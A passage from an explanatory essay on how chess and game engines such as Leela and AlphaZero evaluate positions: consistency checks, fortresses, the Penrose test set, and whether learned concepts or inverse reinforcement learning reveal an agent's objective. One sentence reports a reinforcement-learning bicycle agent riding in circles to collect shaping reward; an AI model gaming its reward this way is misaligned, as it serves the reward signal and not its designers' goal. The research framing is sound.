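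The answer also depends on whether tablebases influenced training. If programmers replaced the result of each self-play game with the tablebase result once six pieces were left, the training target in a won six-piece position would be exactly 1, and any lower value would be an error. Kappe's *Leela endgame training?* describes a separate network, Ender, that used six-piece tablebases in self-play. The change that helped its evaluations most was to start 10% of the games with a random count towards the fifty-move rule. Evaluations of drawn endgames then moved towards zero, for example from 2.5 to 0.2. Haque and colleagues describe the training of Leela's own T networks simply as self-play, as in AlphaZero. If the Leela project also corrected the results with tablebases, imperfect play would justify the low values even less.

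### Positions that should have the same value

When more than seven pieces are on the board, researchers can still look for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a program gives them different values, at least one is wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran four such checks on Leela with a search of 400 nodes.

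The first check rotates or reflects the board, which makes no difference when there are no pawns and no castling. The second swaps the two sides' positions. In the third, a player has only one legal move, so the value should be the same before and after it. The fourth plays the move that Leela recommends, which shouldn't change the value much if the recommendation is good. The table shows how often the two values differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to 1:

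| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

Swapping sides probably causes so little inconsistency because the network's input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move. The figures for rotations and reflections are higher partly because Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference over several versions of each board. They also generated these positions at random, with four pieces on each side and no pawns, and such positions are rare in real games. When they searched for bad cases with a genetic algorithm, differences above 0.5 were four to ten times as common as in a random search with the same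 number of nodes.

Large differences can come from a plain blunder. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%.

Fluri and colleagues treat Leela's value as the expected result under optimal play. If it is instead the expected result of self-play, some of their checks are less strict, because a program that plays worse on a rotated board would get worse results there, and in self-play it sometimes plays a move other than the recommended one. But the forced-move check holds under either interpretation, because every game from the first position continues through the second.

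With a single node, which amounts to no search, playing the recommended move changed the value estimate by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions, compared with 0.03% with 3,200 nodes. Most of the full engine's consistency therefore comes from search.

### Perfect play in Connect Four, Chomp and Nim

Kong and colleagues trained a Connect Four program that chose an optimal move, according to a solver, 78.5% of the time. It made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games, typically making the first within the first two moves. The solver scores quick wins above slow ones, so some of these mistakes may not have changed the result. The program matched the solver in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves.

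Kong and colleagues ran the same test on Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The program played perfectly on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On rectangular boards, which have no such simple strategy, its first move was always a mistake. It matched the solver in 60.9% of moves on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board.

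After also training on the solver's moves, the network played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake. The network can therefore represent the right moves, but self-play failed to teach them. In random positions on the same board, it was right in only 29 of 35 cases, so perfect games from the starting position don't imply perfect play everywhere.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies Nim, where two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. In general, the player to move loses if every column contains an even number of 1s when the heap sizes are written in binary. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, each column contains two 1s, so the player to move loses. Removing a single counter from any heap gives the opponent a winning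 position.

The winning rule for Nim takes seconds to apply, but AlphaZero-style programs learned to play well only with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, the value head did no better than guessing. Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity (whether a number is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn. Without knowing whether a single-counter heap is present, a player can't tell from the rest of the board who is winning. In chess, part of the board is usually informative, since a player with an extra queen there will probably win. Self-play can start from such rough signs and refine them, but Nim has none. In early games, the player with the winning position also loses so often that the pattern is even harder to detect.

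### Winning and its usual signs

Success in chess but not in Nim suggests that the value head learns signs that usually accompany winning instead of a general rule for who wins. Leela's endgame mistakes fit this explanation. In the queen v rook endgame, only about 3% of positions are draws. Haque and colleagues found that the raw policy failed in 2.0% of these, compared with 0.15% of won positions. Drawn positions may also have fewer correct moves, which could explain part of the gap. In the endgames where Black had only a pawn, Sadmine and colleagues found that Leela was less likely to make a mistake in a won position if White was attacking the pawn. The network apparently plays won positions better when there is an obvious target.

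The value head's estimates reflect more than a count of material. In one pawn race that Haque analysed, both players promote, and White then gives a check that wins Black's queen. After the check, each side still has a queen, but the value head rates White's position at 0.99, with the winning capture one move away. Before the race, when the win was a dozen half-moves away, it had rated the winning pawn move as only slightly better than a draw.

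Testing the value head on king and pawn against king would measure how much information it uses beyond material. The material is always the same, but White wins 67.2% of these positions and the rest are draws. A head that used only material would minimize its average squared error, at 0.22, by always giving White 0.672. Leela with 400 simulations makes no mistakes in this endgame, so self-play results should nearly always match the tablebase, and imperfect play could explain little of any remaining error.

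## Fortresses, where material and result come apart

In king and pawn against king, the result can vary even though the material is always the same. A fortress is a more extreme case, in which one side has a large material lead but can't win because it can't break through the other side's set-up.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple fortress. White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7 and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. The pawns block one another, so none of them can move. White's bishop can't attack Black's pawns because they are all on dark squares and it moves only on light ones. White's king can't win them either, because the g7 pawn guards f6, the f6 pawn guards e5, and Black's king stays close to g7. Black moves the king between f8 and e7 until the game is drawn. If White forces Black's king towards the corner,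 it either keeps moving back and forth there or runs out of legal moves, which is stalemate and also a draw.

White is a bishop ahead. The weighted sum of piece values from the earlier worked example, with a weight of 0.2 for a pawn, would give White a value of 0.58. Zahavy and colleagues also use a version with three more light-squared bishops. The extra bishops can't attack Black's pawns either, but they would raise the sum's output to 0.99. The correct value is 0 in both versions. Black's defence is so easy that self-play games should also end in draws, so imperfect play can't justify a high value.

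### Why more search may not help

In this position no capture or pawn move is possible, so every position the search reaches has the same material. Only the fifty-move rule ends the game, 100 half-moves later. An engine that counts material and searches 30 half-moves ahead will still score the position as winning for White. In other fortresses the attacker can delay the draw longer with an occasional pawn move, which resets the count. Averaging over the search tree doesn't correct the error either, just as it doesn't for KataGo's circular groups.

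Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, used this failure to detect fortresses. In a won position, an engine's evaluation normally rises as it searches deeper and finds progress towards the win. In a fortress, the evaluation stays high but stops changing beyond a certain depth, and several moves get almost the same score.

Guid and Bratko's main example comes from a 1970 game between Petrosian and Hazai. Hazai, playing Black, had a lost position and offered his queen. Petrosian's knight took it, a pawn recaptured, and Hazai then closed the board with his remaining pawns. White had a queen against a bishop but no way to break through. The engine Rybka evaluated White's advantage at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Guid and Bratko repeated the test with Rybka and another engine, Houdini, on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual, and the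 evaluations levelled off in all of them.

The detector can also give false alarms. In another position from the manual, Rybka's evaluations were just as flat up to a depth of 20 half-moves, but White can win by sacrificing two of three pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30. An older version of Rybka gave every won position with king and rook against king the same evaluation, 4.92, when it searched four or more half-moves ahead. At a depth of ten, it failed to win 19 of 100 games from such positions, although it won every game at a depth of two.

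A flat evaluation therefore shows only that the engine finds no way to make progress, though one may still exist. Guid and Bratko left testing on a statistically significant set of positions to future work, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Their method also relies on the engine's evaluation being wrong. An evaluator that recognised fortresses would give a value near zero without a deeper search.

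### A transformer that predicts a draw

Monroe and Chalmers describe a computer tournament game in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish but drew by building a fortress. They later gave a position from the game to their largest transformer, without search. Its policy head assigned 92.8% to a king move that they identify as the only one that draws. Its value head gave Leela's side a 2.2% chance of winning, 76.3% of drawing and 21.5% of losing.

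Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and estimated its advantage at 7 pawns. Its evaluation stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers equate an evaluation of 3 with a winning probability of over 99%, so the two programs disagreed about the likely result, not just the size of the advantage.

The separate draw probability matters here because the network's Q of −0.193 (0.022 − 0.215) could equally describe an ordinary position where one side is slightly worse. The 21.5% chance of losing might reflect uncertainty about whether the fortress holds, or a realistic estimate of how often a player would make a mistake, since only one move draws.

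Monroe and Chalmers's earlier example of the trapped rook isn't a fortress, but removing the white pawn that blocks the rook's escape also raises the estimated probability of a draw, from 54.1% to 77.7%. The policy head's probability for the trapping move drops from 37% to 4.76%. They don't verify the result of the altered position, so the change is plausible but unconfirmed.

The network's developers chose both positions to illustrate its strengths, and other positions can favour the other engine. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) compared Stockfish and Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed endgame, and Stockfish did better. The network may also have recognised a familiar arrangement of pieces in the tournament position without working out why the attacker can't get through. Some of the 500 million self-play games in its training set may have contained similar fortresses.

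Using the newer transformers that Monroe and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, Leela won three tournaments that included Stockfish, beating it in the final of one. But fortresses are too rare for tournament results to show how well a network evaluates them.

### The Penrose positions

Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on a larger collection of 53 positions, the Penrose set, named after two positions by the mathematician Roger Penrose. The researchers added variations of those two, fortresses from Guid and Bratko's work and elsewhere, and blocked positions they composed themselves.

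In the best-known Penrose position, Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against four pawns, a lead of 29 points. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

The task is to predict the result, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A program passes if its value after a search is within 0.25 of the right answer, or within 0.1 under a stricter threshold. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero, a diversified version of it, and three conventional engines, including Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses. The diversified version is a single network that can play as ten different players. During training, nine of the ten received an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the other players.

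In the table, the shorter search is 1 million simulations for the AlphaZero programs and 2 minutes for the others. The longer one is 100 million simulations or 20 minutes. The last row is calculated from the published solutions:

| Program | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Diversified version, player trained only to win | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Diversified version, player chosen from search results | 41.5% | 49.7% |
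| Diversified version, at least one of ten players correct | 43.4% | 54.7% |
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| Always answering "draw" | 86.8% | 86.8% |

Diversity helped a little. The team's 54.7% isn't fairly comparable with AlphaZero's 45.3%, because the team had ten attempts at a question with three possible answers, so a team whose values simply varied more would also be right more often. Searching a hundred times as much added only about four percentage points to AlphaZero's score.

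The last row shows a weakness in the set. Of the set's 53 positions, 46 are draws, so a program that always predicts a draw would score higher than every engine. The engines' low scores are still evidence that they misjudge these positions, but a high score wouldn't show that a program can tell a fortress from a position where the attacker breaks through.

Misjudging a fortress doesn't prove that a network counts material either. Zahavy and colleagues examined a version of AlphaZero with much less training. In one of the Penrose positions where Black has far more material, its value head predicted a win for White, even though a material count favors Black. The search then corrected the estimate to a draw. Such positions are very unlike anything in self-play, so the value head's output there may not follow any simple rule.

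### Training from the positions

The less trained version got only 3.6% of the Penrose set right. The researchers then trained a copy that started half its self-play games from the difficult positions, without giving it the solutions. This copy got 96.2% right, or 51 of 53. It got at least five of the seven wins and losses right, so it can't simply have learned to answer "draw". It could have memorised the results, though, since it had played from these positions. When the researchers also varied the starting count towards the fifty-move rule and sampled moves more widely during training, the score rose to 100%.

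Two further tests used positions that the network hadn't trained on. In the first, the researchers trained on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested on the other 17. The network got 15 of them right (88.2%). Many of the 17 were variations of training positions, and always answering "draw" would be expected to do about as well.

In the second, they held out the best-known Penrose position and all 16 of its variations, and trained the network on the other 36 positions. It scored 2 out of 17, although 15 of the 17 are draws. The network had therefore learned about the particular patterns it played from. It hadn't learned to predict draws in strange positions generally, or learned a concept of a fortress that carried over to a new pattern.

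Zahavy and colleagues conclude that these positions are hard because they differ from the training data and because self-play explores too little, not because of a fundamental limit. The 96.2% result supports this, since the same kind of network can represent the right values. It is still unknown whether training on many more kinds of fortress would produce a general concept.

### Positions that differ by one piece

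Some of the Penrose set's variations are more informative than its overall score. In the first two rows below, White takes Hazai's queen and a pawn recaptures. The other three rows start from Penrose's second position and remove one of two black bishops. Material is White's lead in textbook points:

| Position | Material | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| Petrosian v Hazai, before taking the queen | 0 | Win |
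| The same, after the pawn recaptures | +6 | Draw |
| Penrose's second position | −12 | Draw |
| Without the bishop on e6 | −9 | Win |
| Without the bishop on c8 | −9 | Loss |

In the Hazai game, White's material improves but the result gets worse. The last two rows have the same material but opposite results. Without the bishop on e6, White's king can cross the board, take two pawns and promote its own. Without the bishop on c8, Black's pieces have room to get out of the corner. An evaluator that gets all five positions right can't be relying on piece count or a general tendency to predict draws in blocked positions.

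Zahavy and colleagues describe an earlier study built on this idea. In 2021, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses, added or removed pieces, and tested several Leela networks on the results. He called fortresses a causal test, because changing one piece can show what an evaluation depends on. The best network didn't solve every fortress, even with a million simulations. Sometimes the search hardly explored the right move, and making it consider several of Leela's top moves helped. In other cases Leela found the right move but evaluated the position incorrectly, so a test should score the move and the value separately.

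### A fair test set

A fair test would consist entirely of matched pairs, each with one fortress and one nearly identical position where the attacker wins. The simple fortress at the start of this section has such a partner, in which White's bishop is on f2 instead of f7 and White wins with the same material. The bishop now moves on dark squares and can attack Black's pawns. White's king can then reach e6, and White can sacrifice the bishop for the f6 pawn to clear the way for White's own pawns.

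A program would pass a pair only by getting both positions right. Always answering "draw" would score 50% on single positions but 0% on pairs. Guessing at random between a draw and a win would pass 25% of pairs on average, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points for 100 pairs. A second group of pairs should change the material without changing the result, as the three extra bishops do. A network that tracks the result should give both positions in such a pair nearly the same value.

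Researchers would have to choose the positions by a fixed rule before seeing any network's output, and publish the failures along with the successes. Tablebases could confirm the results of positions with up to seven pieces. Positions with more pieces would need a written argument that the barrier holds, as well as a winning line for the partner. Researchers should also keep whole patterns out of training, since Zahavy and colleagues' network did well on variations of familiar positions and badly on a new theme. The count towards the fifty-move rule should start at zero in every position, or a network could predict a draw from the count alone.

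The test should record the value head's win, draw and loss probabilities before search and after searches of increasing length. Researchers could also have the engine play out each position against itself many times. The results would show whether a value below zero for the defender is an error or an accurate prediction of self-play.

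## Whether encoded concepts reveal the objective

AlphaZero's developers know its objective because they wrote the result of the game into its training loss. Someone who had only the finished network would have to infer the objective, perhaps from the concepts inside it. The network encodes material and king safety, and both affect its value estimates. This does not establish that AlphaZero would choose moves that gain material or king safety at the expense of its chance of winning.

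There is good evidence that AlphaZero encodes material, and weaker evidence that its value estimates depend on such concepts. But even if both claims were certain, it wouldn't follow that these concepts reveal AlphaZero's objective.

Suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1, and that a side with an extra rook wins 90% of self-play games and loses the rest. The best output is then 0.8 for those positions and 0 for level ones. If both kinds are equally common, a network that ignores material can do no better than output 0.4 for both, which makes its average squared error 0.16 higher than if it used material. Training that rewards only accurate predictions of the result therefore pushes the network to track material, along with anything else that helps to predict the winner. Similarly, a weather model uses air pressure because it helps to forecast rain, regardless of whether its users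 want rain.

Finding that a network encodes material is therefore almost no evidence about its objective. If 98% of networks trained to win encode material, and 100% of networks trained to collect material do, the finding multiplies the odds that a network was trained to collect material rather than to win by 1/0.98, or about 1.02.

### When a concept acts like a goal

The inference is stronger when it relies on positions where the concept no longer predicts the result. Extra material usually helps a player win, but it doesn't help in a fortress, and holding on to it can mean missing a winning sacrifice. If a program still prefers material in such positions, even when this worsens the result, material influences its play just as a goal would. For predicting the program's next move, it may not matter whether it "wants" material or only overrates it. Possible examples are the high values that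 engines give to fortresses and the late preference for safe moves over winning sacrifices in T82.

More information can sometimes show whether a program favors material by mistake or because material is its goal. If the program only overrates material, it should stop favoring a line once the search reaches the end of the game and finds that the extra material didn't win. A program whose goal is material would still choose that line. T82's missed sacrifices look like mistakes by this test, since the full engine finds nearly all of them with enough search.

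AlphaZero's play under different rules gives more direct evidence. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of nine chess variants. In one variant, players can capture their own pieces, and AlphaZero did so in 52.5% of 10,000 games. Most of the captured pieces were pawns, but 1% were queens, and the researchers describe the queen captures as mostly unnecessary and made in winning positions. If AlphaZero had even a slight preference for material for its own sake, it could have kept the queen and still won. Such a preference could still exist if it were too small to influence the search.

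AlphaZero also does not favor faster wins, because training gives every win a reward of 1. In one game from another variant, White had a clearly winning position and a strong rook check available on move 56, but chose a slower plan and gave checkmate on move 112.

### Two objectives that usually agree

The objectives "win" and "end the game with more material" can require different moves. A player who gives up the queen to force checkmate may win with less material. A player with a queen against a lone king has more material but only draws if the game ends in stalemate. In most positions, however, the same moves serve both objectives.

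Suppose a researcher shows an evaluator 1,000 random positions, each with two possible moves, and the two objectives rank the moves the same way in 95% of such positions. Only about 50 of the 1,000 positions, give or take 7, can distinguish the objectives. In a sample of 50 positions, there is an 8% chance that none can.

Errors make the problem worse. An evaluator that aims to win but makes random mistakes in 5% of positions disagrees with "win" as often as one that aims for material and makes no mistakes:

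| Evaluator | Disagreements with "win" in the 950 shared positions | In the 50 separating positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to win, wrong 5% of the time | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Aims for more material, never wrong | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The overall accuracy is 95% in both cases. Only the distribution of the disagreements distinguishes them, and the researcher can see it only by sorting the positions by whether the objectives agree. Constructing positions where the objectives disagree would be much more efficient than sampling at random, but the researcher first has to think of "more material" as a possible objective.

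### What behaviour leaves open

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its objective. The field that studies this problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what reward an agent is pursuing from the actions it takes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action in every state, and in chess a state is a position. For a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state, π is optimal exactly when

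Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, a)] V^π(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V^π(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards if it follows π, with later rewards discounted. The condition is met when no other action leads, on average, to a higher V^π(s′) than the action the policy chooses.

Many reward functions satisfy this condition. If two of them do, so does their sum. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere also qualifies, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell's method picks the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rule is sensible, but the researchers had to add it because the agent's behaviour alone doesn't single out one reward.

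Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large family of rewards that no amount of optimal behaviour can tell apart. They add to the original reward a term of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, gives each state any number the designer likes, and γ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. They also proved that the form is necessary in a limited sense. Any other addition may lead to worse policies, unless something more is known about the environment.

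In chess, γ can be 1 because games always end, and Φ must then be zero once a game is over. Let Φ be 0.1 times White's material lead in points. White gains 0.5 for winning a rook and loses 0.3 for losing a bishop. When the game ends, White loses 0.1 for each point of its remaining lead. These rewards add up to zero over any complete game that starts with equal material, so the best moves are the same as if only the result counted. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the theorem to games with several players, where potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

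Returning the bonus at the end is essential, because otherwise White would be playing for the result plus a tenth of a point for each point of final material, which is a different objective. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes an example from a bicycle simulation whose designers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

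The theorem has a surprising consequence for anyone who tries to read an objective from a value function. As Klassen's slides show, the value under the new reward is

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

If White is five points ahead and V is 0.6, V′ is 0.1, because White has already received the other 0.5 as reward. A program rewarded for winning material would therefore give material less weight in its value estimates than one rewarded only for the result. If Φ equaled V, V′ would be zero everywhere and a regression would find no concepts in it, even though the program would choose the same moves.

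The ambiguity is wider if the environment is fixed, as it is in chess. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A perfect chess player would choose from the same moves whether a win, draw and loss counted 1, 0 and −1 or 3, 1 and 0, since both scales rank the three results in the same order. The difference matters only when the result is uncertain. A gamble that wins 40% of the time and loses 60% is worth −0.2 on the first scale, less than the 0 for a draw, but 1.2 on the second, more than the 1 for a draw.

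### What the value head adds

Ng and Russell assumed that the observer sees only behaviour, but AlphaZero also outputs a value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed why this could help. They studied agents that maximise reward but are also paid for keeping their choices varied, so the agents give better moves higher probabilities instead of always choosing the best one. For such an agent, any value function v is compatible with the observed policy, and each v corresponds to exactly one reward:

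f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where λ sets how much the agent gains from variety. With n positions and k moves in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each position must add up to 1. The n numbers left over are the values of the n positions. Someone who knew both the policy and the true value function could therefore calculate the reward.

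AlphaZero meets these conditions only roughly, because its policy head imitates a search instead of maximising this kind of reward, and its value head makes errors. Still, the formula suggests a test that concept probes don't provide. If a program is rewarded only for the result, its value estimate shouldn't change on average when it makes an expected capture. In the example with material rewards, the program chooses the same moves, but its value estimate would drop by 0.5 each time White won a rook as expected, because White would have collected that part of the reward.

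This test needs an accurate value head, since one that is inaccurate during unfinished exchanges would also change its estimate after a capture. The test also assumes that the output estimates the agent's future reward. Researchers know this about AlphaZero from its training loss, but for an unknown evaluator, this would be part of what they were trying to find out.

### Piece values under changed rules

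The variants in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* could show whether fitted concept weights reveal a change of objective. Eight variants change which moves are legal but keep the objective. The ninth, Stalemate=win, keeps the same legal moves but gives a player who stalemates the opponent a win instead of a draw, so the training target in those positions changes from 0 to 1.

The researchers fitted piece values to the results of 10,000 fast games of each variant. The table shows some of them next to the classical values, with a pawn counting as 1:

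| Variant | Change | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate=win | Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No-castling | Players can't castle | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
| Torpedo | Pawns can always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
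| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Making stalemate a win lowered the value of the rook by 15% and the other pieces by 3% to 6%. Letting pawns move sideways, in the Pawn-sideways variant, lowered the value of every piece by 38% to 47%, although the objective was the same as in classical chess.

A researcher who saw the Stalemate=win row without its label would conclude that pawns had become a little more valuable, but couldn't tell from the weights that the objective had changed. The new objective can explain the increase in hindsight, because many endings with king and pawn against king are drawn only by stalemate, and the extra pawn now wins them. But the same pattern appears when pawns become more mobile. The No-castling values are also very similar, with the same value for the bishop and a difference of 0.02 for the knight. Tomašev and colleagues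 give no margins of error, so even the difference between the two rook values might be partly noise.

Dividing by the pawn's value may have hidden part of the effect, since all five weights could rise together if the new rule turns many small advantages into wins. The fit also averages over whole games, while the rule mainly affects a few kinds of endgame. A Lichess blog post explains a similar result for the right to move, which added only about a hundredth of a pawn in a fit to game results. The weight measures how much a concept improves predictions across a sample, so the right to move can still be worth far more in a particular position.

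Opening play would have been an equally poor guide. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the policy heads' probabilities for opening moves in classical chess with those in each variant. Stalemate=win diverged least from classical chess, at 2.59, against 5.24 for Self-capture and 24.23 for Pawn-sideways. Kramnik, who assessed the games, had expected the stalemate rule to produce more decisive results. He found that openings and middlegames were very similar to those of ordinary chess and that the significant differences were in endgames.

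The way the games ended would have revealed the new objective immediately. In Stalemate=win, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate, compared with none in classical chess, where stalemate is a draw. The percentage is high partly because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could also have given checkmate, as expected when both count equally as wins.

A single endgame position can also distinguish the two objectives. In one of the paper's examples, White has a king on f5 and knights on f3 and g8, and Black has only a king on h5. It is Black's turn, and Black isn't in check but has no legal move. The position is a draw in classical chess and a win for White in the variant. White's material lead is six points under both sets of rules, and any other concept computed from the pieces alone also has the same value under both. A program's concept of material therefore doesn't show which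 objective it has, so a researcher needs to know how the program scores this position.

### Where the objective could be

If the concepts don't contain the objective, it might be somewhere else in the program. The obvious candidate is the training target, which affects the network only during training. Changing the score for stalemate, for example, produces a different network. Once trained, the network contains parameters shaped by the results of millions of games, but no separate record of what counted as winning.

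The concepts in a value head can't determine the whole program's objective, because that also depends on how the program uses the head's estimates of the result. Suppose programmers reversed the search so that it chose moves leading to the lowest value for the player making them and treated being checkmated as success. The program would now try to lose, but its network would be the same, so every probe for material and king safety would give the same score as before. The estimates would be less accurate, since they predict games in which both players try to win, but they would still help the program lose.

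The search has its own version of the objective because it scores finished games by the rules. If a network trained on classical chess were combined with a search that counts stalemate as a win, the search would find stalemates near the end of the game and play for them. Earlier in the game, the value head would still rate an ending with two knights against a lone king as a draw, so the program would be unlikely to aim for it. The program's objective would therefore depend on how close the game was to its end. KataGo deliberately mixes objectives in a similar way, since its value head predicts wins and losses while its search also gives some weight to the score.

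The objective may also have no separate representation anywhere in the network. A policy head can play strong chess without search, and it needs to represent which moves are good without representing why. If a network is trained on a single objective, that objective is the same in every training example, so the network doesn't need to represent it as something that could vary. Researchers also couldn't train a probe for it, because every position would have the same label.

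Researchers could study a represented objective by training a single network on both classical chess and Stalemate=win, with an extra input indicating which rule applies. The network would need this input to evaluate some endgames correctly. Researchers could then look for a direction that encodes this input and patch it between the two games. If the value of the two-knights position changed from 0 to 1 while the value of a middlegame position stayed almost the same, they would have found the part of the network that represents this piece of the objective, though an ordinary AlphaZero may have no comparable part.

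Wanting material and believing that it is useful can even produce the same behaviour. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives extra reward based on a potential Φ. The other receives no extra reward but starts with value estimates based on Φ. They make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. In the chess example, one learner is rewarded for gaining material and the other starts with higher estimates for positions with more material, so an observer couldn't tell from their play which one had material in its reward.

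### When nobody knows the objective

In chess and Go, the rules state the objective. For a superhuman evaluator with an unknown objective, the question matters most when conditions change. Cao and colleagues make this point using the Lucas critique from economics. A pattern in past behaviour may stop holding under a new policy because people adapt to the policy, and predicting how they will adapt requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

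Encoded concepts may help researchers work out a network's objective. McGrath and colleagues argue that AlphaZero was a hard test, since it never saw human games and plays better than any human. If human concepts appear in AlphaZero, they probably appear in other strong networks too. A list of encoded concepts can then suggest which proxies to check. For example, once probes have found material, researchers can build positions where material and winning conflict, and see which one the evaluator's scores track. They don't need to know the true objective to do this, only two candidates that predict different scores.

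The theory of inverse reinforcement learning also gives some reason to think that the objective can be identified from behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that observing optimal behaviour for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant. Chess variants such as No-castling and Torpedo change the available moves but not the value of winning, so they count as different environments with the same reward. Someone who watched AlphaZero play several of them could rule out many objectives that fit its play in classical chess alone.

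However, Tomašev and colleagues had to retrain AlphaZero for each variant, and they supplied the reward each time. Researchers who could do this with an unknown evaluator would already have access to its objective. If they instead put the finished evaluator in a new environment, its behaviour may no longer be optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply. Cao and colleagues add that small errors in measuring the agent's behaviour can become large errors in the inferred reward if the environments aren't different enough.

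McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that matching a network's representation to what a person means by a concept remains an open problem. A value network could also rely on a proxy that no human has named, and then nobody would think to build the positions that expose it.

Another obstacle is that, without exact answers like those in a tablebase, a surprising estimate from a superhuman evaluator has at least three possible explanations. The estimate may be more accurate than the experts' judgment, it may be a mistake, or it may be an estimate of something other than what the experts care about. Consistency checks like those Fluri and colleagues ran on Leela can expose some mistakes, but they only compare the evaluator's estimates with one another, so an evaluator that perfectly predicted final material instead of the result could pass all of them.
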